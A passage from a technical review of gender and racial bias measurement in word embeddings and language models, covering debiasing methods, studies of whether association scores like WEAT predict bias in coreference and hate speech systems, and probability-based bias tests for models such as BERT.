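Gender information can even make a system fairer. Suppose the skill number comes from a test that underrates every woman by half a point and overrates every man by half a point, while the labels record true ability. The best weights, (1, 0.5), then cancel the test's error. Without the gender number, women would score below equally able men. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) proves that adding any feature from a broad class can make the most accurate classifier fairer or less fair, depending on the classifier's other inputs.

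They also proved that no useful representation can guarantee equal acceptance rates between two groups for every pool of applicants. Any system that accepts some people and rejects others must accept at least one member of one group and reject at least one member of the other. In a pool made up only of people like these two, the acceptance rate is 100% for one group and 0% for the other. Such a pool is extreme, so the theorem doesn't show that unfair outcomes are likely.

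### Removing a gender direction

The best-known attempt to remove gender from word vectors predates these results. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) used word2vec vectors trained on Google News. They took ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "woman" and "man", and subtracted one vector from the other in each pair. They then found the single direction that best summarised the ten differences, which they called the gender direction, g.

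The next step, "neutralize", removes that direction from every word that is not gendered by definition:

new w = (w − (w·g)g) / length of (w − (w·g)g)

As in RIPA, w·g measures how far w extends along g. The division restores the vector to length 1. The last step, "equalize", adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that they differ only along g. Afterwards, "babysit" is equally close to both. An association test that uses equalized pairs as its gender terms therefore gives every neutralized word a score of exactly zero.

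Bolukbasi and colleagues had people judge the 150 strongest "she" and "he" analogies from word vectors before and after altering the vectors to reduce gender bias. A majority of judges called 19% of the analogies stereotyped before the change and 6% afterwards. For "he is to doctor as she is to", the original vectors gave "nurse" and the altered ones gave "physician". Scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogy barely changed.

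Bolukbasi and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the new vectors can be used in applications "without amplifying gender bias". Their experiments don't establish this, because they did not train an application on the vectors. They did recognize part of the problem, which they called indirect bias. "Receptionist" lay closer to "softball" than to "football", and they attributed 67% of its similarity to "softball" to gender. They reported some improvement on this example but had no agreed standard to measure it against. Some similarities between gendered words are also legitimate, as with "mathematician" and "geometry", which both lean male but would belong together anyway.

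### Recovering gender from the debiased vectors

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested how much gender information survives debiasing in the 2016 vectors and in GN-GloVe, a version of GloVe trained to concentrate gender in one number that users can drop. In the first experiment, they took the 500 most male and 500 most female words according to the original vectors, excluding words gendered by definition, and used an algorithm to sort them into two clusters without gender labels. In the second, they took 5,000 strongly gendered words, trained a classifier on 1,000 of them and used it to predict whether each of the other 4,000 leaned male or female in the original vectors. Guessing would give 50% accuracy in both experiments.

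| Experiment | word2vec, before | word2vec, after | Ordinary GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Gender predicted correctly | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

Both methods change a word's position relative to "he" and "she" but leave most of its similarities to other words unchanged. "Nurse" is no longer nearer to female terms than to male ones, but it's still near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg argue that a résumé classifier trained on biased decisions could learn to penalise one such word and extend the penalty to its neighbours.

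These figures describe extreme cases. The most female words included "petite", "bra" and "breastfeeding", and the most male words included "rookie", "burly" and "training camp". An algorithm could separate many of these by topic, and any method that preserves the words' meanings will preserve some of that separation. Gonen and Goldberg also didn't train a résumé classifier, so they showed that the cues are available but not that a system would use them.

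Their results count against one word list more than against association tests in general. When they ran WEAT on the debiased vectors with men's and women's first names as the gender terms, all three stereotyped associations they tested were still statistically significant: names with career and family, with mathematics and the arts, and with science and the arts. The test could detect the remaining bias as long as the tester didn't use the same words as the debiasing method.

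Ethayarajh and colleagues show mathematically that, under the assumptions of their earlier proofs, removing every direction defined by a set of word pairs is equivalent to training on text with no bias with respect to those pairs. The guarantee requires vectors that have not been rescaled to length 1 and the removal of all the difference vectors, not just one summary direction. The 2016 method met neither condition. Even when both hold, the guarantee covers only the chosen pairs, which may be why words still cluster by gender.

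*Null It Out* (2020) trains a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors, removes the direction the classifier relied on, and repeats the process with a new classifier, because several directions can each carry part of the same information. The method aims to stop linear classifiers, which draw a flat boundary through the space, from predicting gender. A system with several layers can draw curved boundaries, so it may still be able to recover gender from the vectors.

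### How debiasing can strengthen the signal

Debiasing word vectors can also make a system more biased. In *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019) trained a neural network to identify people's occupations from 397,340 online biographies. They measured the difference in recall between men and women, averaged over 28 occupations. The gap was 0.091 with ordinary GloVe vectors and 0.119 with vectors debiased by the 2016 method.

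Their explanation starts from the neutral words, which make up about 95% of a biography. In ordinary vectors, each of these words leans slightly toward one gender, and together they partly obscure the signal from "he" and "she". The 2016 method removes this lean from the neutral words but deliberately keeps gender in the gendered ones, which leaves a clearer signal. A probe on the network's last layer gives this account only modest support. It identified the person's gender 86% of the time with ordinary vectors and 88% with debiased ones.

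Prost and colleagues then removed the gender direction from every word, including "he" and "she", and gave both words in each gendered pair the same vector. The gap fell to 0.069 and the probe's accuracy to 66%, with almost no loss in classifying occupations. Removing the direction without merging the pairs gave a gap of 0.103, still above the original. They report no margins of error, so the smaller differences may be noise. Still, the result shows that a change that lowers an embedding-level score by design can coincide with a wider performance gap.

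### Biased labels and a remaining cue

A variant of the hiring example shows how a system can discriminate even when its word vectors pass the association test. This variant replaces the gender number with one for sport, which is +1 if the application mentions softball and −1 if it mentions football. Suppose that equal numbers of women and men apply, that 80% of the women and 20% of the men mention softball, and that skill is unrelated to gender or sport. If the word vectors for the two sports are equally close to "he" and "she", the association test detects no bias.

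When the program is trained on the biased ratings, in which women lost half a point and men gained half a point, the best-fitting weights are 1 for skill and −0.3 for sport. Women average +0.6 on sport and men −0.6, so women score on average 0.36 points below equally skilled men. Deleting gender shrinks the gap from 1 point to 0.36.

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, studied this process in 1,112 real applications to a master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20. The researchers treated these scores as the truth and made biased copies by raising men's scores and lowering women's by an average of b points, with b between 0 and 2.5. They used an OpenAI model to turn the résumés, essays, letters and transcripts into vectors, leaving out explicit demographic data. Their main system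 was a weighted sum like the one in the hiring example, but with about 1,000 numbers for each applicant.

The researchers first checked whether the vectors revealed gender. A classifier predicted it with an AUC (area under the curve) of 99.6%. The AUC is the chance that the classifier rates a randomly chosen man as more likely to be male than a randomly chosen woman, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. After the researchers replaced names, pronouns and other explicit signs of gender with neutral wording, the AUC was still 81.3%.

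To measure bias, they produced a male and a female version of each application and compared the predicted scores. They proved that, if the error in the labels depends only on gender, a system that predicts those labels as well as its vectors allow has

bias = bias with true labels + 2b × D

where D is how much more probable the vectors make it that the applicant is a man when the system reads the male version. In these applications D was 0.91, close to its maximum of 1, so nearly all of the bias in the labels passed into the system. At b = 2.5, the formula gives men an advantage of about 3.9 points. When the researchers admitted the 20% of applicants with the highest predicted scores, almost no women were left.

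When the researchers repeated the work with a different embedding model, for which D was 0.67, the system took on less of the bias in the labels. So how easily a classifier could infer gender from the vectors helped to predict the system's behaviour, but WEAT doesn't measure this. In the first hiring example, the vectors reveal gender perfectly but contain no stereotype about skill.

Isley and colleagues propose a different kind of vector, with 396 features that admissions staff consider relevant, such as grades in particular courses. These "rubric embeddings" predicted gender with an AUC of only 61.7%, and the systems trained on them showed almost no bias between the male and female versions. But when the researchers biased the labels in favour of business, economics and engineering majors, who were mostly men, the systems learned to overvalue those subjects. The comparison of male and female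 versions still showed almost no bias, because changing an applicant's name and pronouns doesn't change their major.

This evidence is limited because the researchers added the label bias themselves, in a simple form, and the applications came from one programme. The vectors also represent whole documents, not single words, and nobody ran an association test on them.

### Gender as a stand-in for missing information

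Bias can appear even when the labels are fair. In the admissions study, the system trained on the officers' original scores rated the male version of an application 0.64 (± 0.56) points lower than the female one. Isley and colleagues attribute this to information missing from the vectors.

The hiring example shows how a model trained on perfectly fair labels could still be biased. Suppose that merit is skill plus public service, but the vectors contain only skill and gender. If women average 0.3 on service and men −0.3, training gives weights of 1 on skill and 0.3 on gender. The model uses gender as a proxy for service, so a woman scores 0.6 points above a man with the same skill and service record.

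The researchers proved that, for systems that use a weighted sum, the bias can be calculated by taking each number's average change between the male and female versions, multiplying it by that number's weight, and adding up the results. In the first hiring example, the gender number changes by −2 and its weight is −0.5, which gives the gap of 1. A number contributes only if it changes with gender and its weight isn't zero.

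Adding the rubric features to the vectors almost eliminated the bias against men, which fits this explanation, although the original estimate was imprecise. Isley and colleagues suggest that missing information about merit might also explain why a hiring tool built by Amazon reportedly penalised résumés containing the word "women's". The usual explanation is that past hiring decisions were biased, and the researchers had no data from Amazon's system to distinguish between the two.

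### Bias that only the vectors supply

These examples prove that a vector score and a system's behaviour can diverge, but not that they often do. Testing that requires experiments that alter the vectors and retrain the system. The examples are also consistent with vectors causing bias that a system would otherwise lack. In the hiring example, if the vectors contained only information about skill, the program could not learn to treat equally skilled men and women differently, however biased its labels were.

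Sentiment classifiers, which rate text as positive or negative, provide the clearest evidence that a system can pick up bias from its word vectors. ConceptNet's *How to make a racist AI without really trying*, a 2017 tutorial, trains one on the GloVe vectors of words from standard lists of positive and negative terms. The training labels apply to words such as "fragile" and "easygoing", not to people. Yet the classifier gives "My name is Emily" a score of 2.23 and "My name is Shaniqua" a score of −0.47. A program that counted the listed words would find no sentiment in either sentence, so the difference comes from the vectors.

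The tutorial then changes the vectors and keeps everything else the same. It measures bias by an F-value, which compares how much the scores of names differ between four ethnic groups with how much they differ within each group. The F-value was 13.0 with GloVe, 15.6 with word2vec and 3.8 with Numberbatch. Numberbatch, ConceptNet's own set of vectors, includes a debiasing step based on the 2016 method, but it also draws on different data, so the debiasing may not account for the whole reduction.

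Sweeney and Najafian (2019), in *A Transparent Framework for Evaluating Unintended Demographic Bias in Word Embeddings*, turned the same idea into a measure. They trained a classifier on sentiment words and applied it to terms for nationalities or religions. The result is zero if every term is equally likely to be rated negative, and it grows as the ratings become more unequal. For nationalities, it was 0.62 with GloVe, 0.19 with word2vec and 0.01 with ConceptNet's vectors. Sweeney and Najafian assumed that the sentiment labels were unbiased and kept the classifier simple so that it would add little bias of its own.

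In both demonstrations, the choice of vectors greatly affected the system's bias. It is less clear whether WEAT would have identified the better vectors. In the 2017 tests of European-American and African-American names, GloVe had a much larger effect size than word2vec, but ConceptNet's classifier was slightly more biased with word2vec. The comparison is rough because the tutorial used a different set of GloVe vectors and added Hispanic and Muslim names.

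## Experiments that change the bias in word vectors and retrain the system

A developer who debiases word vectors usually hopes that the system built on them will become fairer. To test whether it does, researchers make several versions of the same vectors with different amounts of bias, train a system on each version and measure how the systems treat different groups. If bias scores for the vectors can predict bias in the system, systems trained on higher-scoring vectors should show wider performance gaps between groups.

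### Early comparisons on WinoBias

The paper that introduced WinoBias included a small experiment of this kind. Zhao and colleagues took a neural coreference system, replaced its GloVe vectors with ones debiased by the 2016 method, and retrained it. The gap between pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences fell from 21.3 to 7.9 points of F1 on Type 1 sentences and from 16.1 to 0.9 on Type 2. (Both versions of the system learned from text in which neutral codes such as "E1" replaced people's names.)

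The labelled training text, OntoNotes, was biased too. Over 80% of the people it refers to with a gendered pronoun are male, and its references to men are more than twice as likely to include a job title as its references to women. When Zhao and colleagues kept the ordinary vectors but added a copy of the training text with the genders swapped, the gaps fell to 5.9 and 2.8 points. When they changed the vectors as well, the gaps were 1.1 and 2.1 points, and neither was statistically significant. For Type 1 sentences, the two separate reductions (13.4 and 15.4 points) add up to more than the whole original gap, so part of the bias seems to have depended on both sources, and removing either one removed that part.

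Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Double-Hard Debias*, trained the same kind of coreference system on eight versions of GloVe. All seven altered versions had narrower gaps than the original on both types of sentence. Five of the eight show the range:

| Vectors | Type 1 gap | Type 2 gap |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered GloVe | 29.0 | 15.2 |
| 2016 method | 19.7 | 2.3 |
| GN-GloVe | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| 2016 method, applied to every word | 10.4 | 3.6 |
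| Double-Hard Debias | 7.7 | 0.9 |

Double-Hard Debias removes a direction related to word frequency and then applies the 2016 method. To choose the direction, the researchers removed each candidate and checked how well an algorithm could still sort strongly gendered words into male and female clusters, as in Gonen and Goldberg's test. They chose the direction whose removal made the sorting least accurate. The coreference system trained on the resulting vectors was the fairest in the comparison, which is a point in favour of such embedding-level tests.

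WEAT was less reliable. GN-GloVe cut the Type 1 gap by more than half, but it showed a statistically significant bias on the WEAT comparison of mathematics and the arts with male and female names, while unaltered GloVe did not. A developer who used that test to choose between the two would have rejected GN-GloVe, even though it made the system fairer.

Static vectors can affect a system's measured bias even when the system also gets word meaning from other sources. *Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection* (2021) describes a coreference system that combined static vectors with contextual ones. Debiasing only the static vectors reduced the system's gap on WinoBias.

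These results all come from coreference resolution. In the occupation classifier that Prost and colleagues built, the 2016 method widened the gap between men and women. The same change to the vectors can evidently help one system and harm another. Comparing a few versions of the vectors can't show how well a bias test score predicts which will happen.

### The design of the 2021 study

In a paper first released in 2020 and published at a conference in August 2021, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues measured this relationship across hundreds of trained models. They wrote that they knew of no earlier research confirming that debiasing word vectors reduces bias in applications. The WinoBias results above are evidence that it does for one task, but nobody had tested whether the WEAT score correlates with the gap.

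Each experiment had five steps:

1. Train word2vec or fastText vectors.
2. Raise or lower their bias, either by changing the training text or by moving the finished vectors.
3. Compute the WEAT effect size.
4. Train a coreference system or a hate speech detector on the vectors, keeping them frozen.
5. Measure the system's gap in precision or recall.

The researchers repeated steps 2 to 5 with different amounts of bias and computed the correlation between the WEAT scores and the system's bias. Freezing the vectors during training ensures that the system uses the same vectors that WEAT scored.

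The word vectors for coreference were trained on about 440 million words of Wikipedia. Those for hate speech detection were trained on tweets posted in 2019, with about 38 million words in English and 143 million in Spanish. The coreference system was the neural one from the WinoBias paper. The hate speech detector was a convolutional neural network, a standard design that classifies text by detecting short, informative runs of words.

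The first way of changing the bias was to resample the training text. The researchers lowered the bias by removing some sentences that fit a stereotype, such as "She was a talented housekeeper", and raised it by removing some that went against a stereotype, such as "He was a talented housekeeper". They always removed less than 5% of the text.

The second way was Attract-Repel, an algorithm that Mrkšić, Vulić and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints*. Vectors learned from neighbouring words place "cheap" and "expensive" close together because the words appear in similar sentences, even though they are opposites. Attract-Repel takes pairs of synonyms and antonyms from dictionaries, pulls the synonyms together and pushes the antonyms apart. It also penalises moving any vector far from its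 starting point, which preserves the other information in the vectors.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues gave the algorithm stereotypes in place of dictionary entries. To lower the bias, they treated "she" and "housekeeper" as antonyms and "she" and "analyst" as synonyms. To raise it, they did the reverse.

They avoided the 2016 method because it leaves most words among the same neighbours, so they expected it to change the WEAT score without changing the system. Plots of the vectors confirmed that their own two methods regrouped the words. This choice of methods makes the experiment a fairer test of WEAT, since WEAT would have been more likely to fail with a superficial method.

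Both methods need lists of words to alter. The researchers combined the words from the three standard gender tests (career and family, mathematics and the arts, science and the arts), added words with similar vectors, and removed odd words by hand. This left 200 to 400 words. They then scored the vectors with the original short lists. In the career test, they replaced the first names with words such as "he" and "sister", because WinoBias sentences contain no names.

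The Spanish tests needed new word lists because a translated test would partly measure grammar. Words that share a grammatical gender tend to have closer vectors, and "ciencia" (science) and "escultura" (sculpture) are both feminine. The new lists contain the masculine and feminine forms of each word, such as "científico" and "científica". Another test compared how close names associated with migrants and names associated with non-migrants were to pleasant and unpleasant words.

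### Results by task and language

With two algorithms, two kinds of gap and eight pairings of a task with a WEAT test, there were 32 experiments. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues looked for a clear positive correlation in each of them and report the results in scatterplots and words:

| System and type of bias | word2vec | fastText |
|---|---|---|
| English coreference, gender | Moderate positive correlation for both precision and recall | None |
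| English hate speech, gender | None overall; for recall, positive with Attract-Repel and negative with resampling | The same pattern, but stronger |
| Spanish hate speech, gender | None | Moderate negative correlation for precision |
| Spanish hate speech, migrants | Some negative correlations for precision | Positive correlation for recall, with resampling only |

The researchers expected coreference to show the clearest relationship, because WinoBias and WEAT both deal with work and gender. They suggest that fastText behaved differently because it builds each word's vector partly from fragments of its spelling. The vector for "childish" includes pieces it shares with "child" and with every other word containing "ch". Changing the sentences about one word therefore also changes the vectors of many unrelated words, in ways that are hard to predict.

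The English hate speech result is perhaps the most damaging for WEAT. Suppose the unaltered vectors have an effect size of 1 and the detector has a recall gap of 4 points. Resampling and Attract-Repel both lower the effect size to 0, but resampling widens the gap to 6 points while Attract-Repel narrows it to 2. These numbers are invented, but the directions of change match the study's. A developer who knew only that the score had fallen to 0 could not tell whether the detector had become more or less fair. Pooling the two methods cancels the opposite trends, so the combined data show no correlation.

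With unaltered vectors, the choice of embedding algorithm alone reversed the gap in precision between hate speech aimed at men and at women. Detectors using fastText had 10 points higher precision on hate speech aimed at men, while those using word2vec had 4 points lower. The gap in recall was the same for both algorithms.

The Spanish results are weaker evidence. Each type of bias had only one WEAT test, and the vectors were harder to alter. Spanish words have more forms than English ones, and the added words came mostly from formal writing, which is a poor match for tweets. Many of the measurements clustered in the middle of the range, making any trend hard to detect. The researchers think the one positive correlation for migrants is probably noise. The gender experiment also seems to have mixed two kinds of bias. According to the paper, the researchers altered the vectors with pleasant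 and unpleasant words but scored them with words for science and the arts.

The title of the paper, *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, is stronger than its results. The abstract makes the more careful claim that no reliable correlation holds across all the tasks and languages. That is enough to support the paper's main recommendation, to stop using WEAT to measure progress in debiasing. Anyone who wants to rely on the score would first have to find a combination of word lists, algorithm, task and debiasing method for which it works, which requires testing finished systems anyway.

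### The objection about mismatched word lists

Taisei Katô and Yusuke Miyao objected in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* that most of these experiments compared two different biases. The WEAT test of mathematics and the arts concerns gender bias about school subjects, while WinoBias concerns gender bias about occupations. Moving "algebra" away from "he" need not affect how a system treats "physician".

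The word lists support this. The standard career list consists of "executive", "management", "professional", "corporation", "salary", "office", "business" and "career". None of the 40 occupations in WinoBias appears in that list or among the target words of the other two gender tests. The mismatch is larger for hate speech, since it is hard to see why a link between men and careers would make a detector miss abuse aimed at women.

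Katô and Miyao therefore took their word lists from the data used to test each system. For WinoBias, the target words were the dataset's stereotypically male and female occupations. The attribute words were "he" and "him" on one side and "she" and "her" on the other.

Hate speech data have no such ready-made lists. Katô and Miyao used pointwise mutual information to find words that are unusually common in tweets with one label, and then chose from them by hand. The hateful list for the gender test includes "evil", "stupid", "hate" and several swear words. The harmless list includes "thanks", "win" and "liked", but also "long", "national" and a dash. Some of these have little to do with being harmless, so these lists probably match the detector's task less well than the occupation lists match WinoBias.

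They also used 45 versions of the vectors for each set of word lists and each algorithm, more than twice as many as in the 2021 study. These were the unaltered vectors, 20 versions from resampling and 24 from Attract-Repel. They trained the same kinds of system and repeated the experiment with the standard WEAT lists for comparison.

### Matched lists and coreference

For coreference, the correlation went from almost nothing to very strong. The table gives the lowest and highest correlations between the WEAT effect size and the WinoBias gap, across precision, recall and F1:

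| Vectors and sentence type | Standard lists | WinoBias lists |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec, Type 1 | 0.03 to 0.11 | 0.83 to 0.84 |
| word2vec, Type 2 | −0.16 to −0.09 | 0.90 to 0.91 |
| fastText, Type 1 | −0.12 to −0.08 | 0.91 |
| fastText, Type 2 | −0.22 to −0.17 | 0.88 to 0.89 |

These are Spearman correlations, which compare rankings. A value of 1 means that ranking the vectors by score gives the same order as ranking the systems built on them by the size of their gap. The 2021 study used Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line.

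With the new lists, fastText did about as well as word2vec. This weakens the 2021 explanation that shared fragments of spelling made the effects of debiasing unpredictable. If that were right, fastText should have done worse with the new lists too.

Katô and Miyao also failed to reproduce the one clear success of the 2021 study, finding almost no correlation for word2vec and coreference with the standard lists, where the 2021 study had found a moderate one. The length of the lists of words to alter may explain this. The 2021 researchers expanded them with up to 100 neighbours, while Katô and Miyao used 10, to keep out unsuitable words. The longer lists may have picked up more occupations, and the 2021 paper's examples of altered words include "housekeeper" and "analyst". If so, those lists overlapped with WinoBias by accident, which would support the objection. But the studies also differed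 in the amount of Wikipedia text and in how far they moved the vectors.

### A second score, based on a classifier

Katô and Miyao repeated every comparison using Relative Negative Sentiment Bias, or RNSB, the measure Sweeney and Najafian used to compare GloVe with ConceptNet's vectors. Its inventors wanted a score more directly connected to discrimination than distances between vectors are. Because RNSB trains a small classifier, it also resembles a real system more closely than WEAT does.

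The classifier gives each identity term a probability of being negative. Dividing each probability by their total gives shares P₁, …, Pₜ for the t terms, and the score is

RNSB = sum of Pᵢ × log(Pᵢ × t) over all t terms

If three terms have probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, their shares are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, and RNSB is about 0.06 with natural logarithms.

This version has a drawback for experiments that both raise and lower bias. It is never negative, so it can't distinguish a stereotype from its reverse. For two groups of words, Katô and Miyao replaced it with

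(f₂ − f₁) / (f₁ + f₂)

where f₁ and f₂ are the average probabilities that the classifier assigns to the two groups. Probabilities of 0.3 and 0.6 give 0.33, and swapping them gives −0.33.

With the WinoBias lists, RNSB scores correlated with the system's gap at 0.56 to 0.67, well below WEAT's correlations. Systems with similar RNSB scores often had very different gaps, so Katô and Miyao consider RNSB unreliable for estimating the gap. A likely reason is that its classifier was trained on only four words, "he", "him", "she" and "her". A score that looks more like a system doesn't necessarily predict the system's gap better.

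### What changed besides the measurement

It would be natural to conclude that the 2021 study simply used the wrong lists for scoring, and that WEAT predicts bias once the lists are right. The 2024 experiment doesn't establish this, because the lists used to alter the vectors changed as well. When Katô and Miyao scored with the WinoBias occupations, they had also used those occupations, with some neighbouring words, to choose which sentences to remove and which vectors to move. Only two of the four possible combinations have results:

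| Lists used to alter the vectors | Scored with standard lists | Scored with WinoBias lists |
|---|---|---|
| Standard lists, expanded | −0.22 to 0.11 | Not tested |
| WinoBias lists, expanded | Not tested | 0.83 to 0.91 |

In the successful case, the researchers moved "secretary" towards or away from "she", WEAT measured the distance between the same words, and WinoBias tested whether the system connected them. This shows that the distance affects what the system does, but not that WEAT could identify the more biased system when nobody had altered the vectors in this way.

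Testing the missing combination at the top right would help to separate the two explanations. If WEAT with occupation lists still predicted the gap after changes to words about mathematics and the arts, its success would be due to the choice of scoring lists. But those changes might hardly affect how a system treats physicians and secretaries, in which case the differences between the systems would come mostly from chance variation in training, and no score could predict them.

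Each correlation in the 2024 study comes from versions of a single set of vectors, which differ mainly in the bias that the researchers changed. Developers often choose instead between vectors made with different algorithms, such as GloVe and word2vec, or from different text. These vectors differ in many other respects that could affect the system's gap, so a correlation of 0.9 in the study could be much lower among them.

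### The gap at a score of zero

Even where the correlation is strong, a system can be unfair when its word vectors score zero for bias. Katô and Miyao found an F1 gap of about 0.1, or 10 points on the 100-point scale, with word2vec vectors whose WEAT effect size was 0 on the WinoBias lists. Correlation can't detect this problem, because it would stay the same if every system's gap were 10 points wider.

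Some of the remaining gap probably comes from OntoNotes, which Katô and Miyao also used to train their systems. The WinoBias paper showed that the imbalance between men and women in OntoNotes adds to the bias, and changing the vectors doesn't correct the text. The vectors for individual occupations may also contribute, through leanings toward men or women that cancel out in the effect size.

Katô and Miyao therefore warn against replacing WinoBias with WEAT, since a developer might underestimate the bias. They agree on this with Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, although the two studies got different results. Katô and Miyao found one of the special combinations that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had said might exist in their 2021 paper.

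Replacing WinoBias with WEAT would not save much work either. The word lists that made WEAT predictive came from WinoBias, so anyone who can use them already has the data for testing the system. Training one coreference system took Katô and Miyao about an hour and a quarter on one graphics processor. Training one set of word2vec vectors on Wikipedia took about four hours on nine ordinary processors. A WEAT score based on the matched lists might still help narrow down many candidate vectors before the final test.

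### Why hate speech was different

Taking the lists from the data did not produce strong correlations for hate speech. Katô and Miyao compared tweets aimed at men with tweets aimed at women, as in 2021. They also compared tweets that a language model classified as white-sounding with those it classified as African-American-sounding. The correlations with WEAT on the new lists were:

| Groups | Vectors | Precision gap | Recall gap | F1 gap |
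|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | word2vec | −0.11 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Men and women | fastText | −0.14 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| White- and African-American-sounding | word2vec | 0.24 | −0.20 | −0.04 |
| White- and African-American-sounding | fastText | 0.09 | −0.13 | −0.23 |

A useful score should not have a positive correlation with every gap in this table. Suppose a detector starts out treating both dialects equally. In each, it flags 70 of 100 hateful tweets and 10 harmless ones, so precision is 87.5% and recall is 70%. If the vectors for African-American English then move closer to hateful words, the detector flags more tweets in that dialect, perhaps 80 of the hateful ones and 40 harmless ones. Precision there falls to 66.7%, but recall rises to 80%. Measured as white minus African-American, the precision gap grows from 0 to about 21 points, while the recall gap goes from 0 to −10.

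For race, then, Katô and Miyao expected a positive correlation with the precision gap and a negative one with the recall gap. For gender they expected the opposite, because a positive score on their gender lists means male words lie closer to hateful ones. F1 combines precision and recall, so they expected it to change less. This reasoning raises a problem for the 2021 study, which counted only positive correlations as successes for both measures, because a working score might produce some negative correlations in hate speech detection if the lists match the task.

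Katô and Miyao conclude that the results do not fit their expectations well, because the correlations are so small. However, all eight WEAT correlations for precision and recall have the expected sign, which is a hint of a real but weak relationship. It is only a hint because precision and recall tend to move in opposite directions, so the eight results are not independent. Only one of the twelve correlations in the table (0.33) had a p-value below 0.05, and one such result among twelve could easily be chance.

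Katô and Miyao hypothesize that the two tasks differ because of what each system has to do, but they acknowledge that they could not show why the tasks differ. In a WinoBias sentence, the system must connect a pronoun to one of two occupations, and WEAT measures the closeness of exactly these words. A hate speech detector judges a whole tweet. "My stupid bus is late again" contains a word from the hateful list but attacks nobody, and a hateful tweet may contain no word from the list. A score based on single words misses whatever the detector learns from their combination.

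Another possible reason is that the lists for hate speech were less well matched, as the dash among the harmless words suggests. The gaps may also have been harder to measure. The test data contain 1,837 tweets aimed at men and 1,594 aimed at women, and only the hateful ones count towards recall. In 2021, the recall gap varied much less across versions of the vectors than the precision gap. When real differences are small, chance variation between training runs can hide them and weaken the correlation.

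Elsafoury (2023), in *Thesis Distillation*, also found no consistent pattern in hate speech detection. She built detectors on five sets of frozen static vectors, including sets trained on Urban Dictionary and on the message boards 4chan and 8chan. She compared WEAT, RNSB and two other scores with the detectors' F1 on five collections of posts, and the correlations varied from one collection to another. These correlations are weak evidence about fairness, because overall F1 measures how well a detector works, not how differently it treats two groups. With only five sets of vectors, even a fairly strong relationship would be hard to detect.

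### Later research

No one appears to have repeated the 2021 study with static vectors in 2025 or 2026. Research has mostly moved to language models, where mismatched measures have also led to conflicting findings, according to *Bias after Prompting* (2025). *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) cites the 2021 result as evidence that association scores and behaviour can diverge. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) is more cautious about applying the result to current systems, because coreference resolution and abuse detection with static vectors differ substantially from the decisions that language models now make.

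## Comparisons of representation scores and behaviour in language models

Experiments on static vectors need many altered copies of one set of vectors. Language models such as BERT allow a simpler design because dozens are free to download. Researchers can score each model's internal representations and its outputs for bias, then check whether the two scores rise together. Three studies from 2022 and 2023 found mostly weak or inconsistent correlations, while one from 2025 found correlations of at least 0.94. Much of this disagreement arises because the studies correlated different things.

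### From word vectors to sentences

BERT gives "nurse" a different vector in every sentence, so researchers must choose a sentence before running WEAT on it. The Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), by May and colleagues (2019), puts each word into a bland template such as "This is the nurse" and applies the WEAT formula to a vector for the whole sentence. In BERT, this is the vector of a special marker that opens every input. The Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT), by Guo and Caliskan (2021), uses short passages from Reddit instead of templates and applies the formula to the vector of the word itself.

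SEAT's templates are supposed to carry no meaning that could affect the result. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues, 2022) tested this on one version of BERT. The researchers drew 20 random sets of stereotypically male and female professions and scored each set with several templates. If the templates were neutral, they would all rank the 20 sets in about the same order. Many of the correlations between templates were weak, and some were negative. Even "There is the ..." and "The ... is there", which contain the same words, did not agree closely. Agreement improved when the researchers used the profession's own vector, as CEAT does, instead of the vector for the whole sentence.

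A SEAT score therefore depends on the template and the choice of vector as well as the word lists. It also has WEAT's problems with cosine similarity, including that vectors cluster in a narrow cone.

### Tests that use probabilities

Language models also assign probabilities to words, and several bias tests use these instead of vectors. The log probability bias score, which Kurita and colleagues introduced in 2019, measures how much a profession raises the probability of a pronoun:

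association of "he" with "doctor" = log [p("he") in "___ is a doctor" / p("he") in "___ is a ___"]

The score is this association minus the same quantity for "she". Delobelle and colleagues report that the original BERT fills the blank in "___ is a doctor" with "He" 62% of the time and "She" 32%. Suppose, using invented figures, that the probabilities are 50% and 25% when the profession is blank too. The ratios are then 1.24 and 1.28, and the score is about −0.03. "He" is almost twice as likely as "she" in the sentence about a doctor, but the score shows almost no bias because "he" is also twice as likely when the profession is blank. Researchers who studied a Dutch model instead treated the general preference for male pronouns as the bias.

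StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs use pairs of sentences written by online workers. One StereoSet pair consists of "The Iranian man might be a terrorist individual" and the same sentence with "hardworking" in place of "terrorist". The stereotype score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, so a model with no overall preference would score 50%. CrowS-Pairs compares only the probabilities of the words that both sentences share, so that a rare word in one sentence doesn't decide the result. In 2021, Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues found many ambiguous or faulty pairs in both datasets.

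Researchers call these tests "intrinsic" too, although they don't measure distances between vectors. They are based on the probabilities a model uses to fill in blanks or write text, so they are closer to its behaviour than WEAT is.

### Nineteen models

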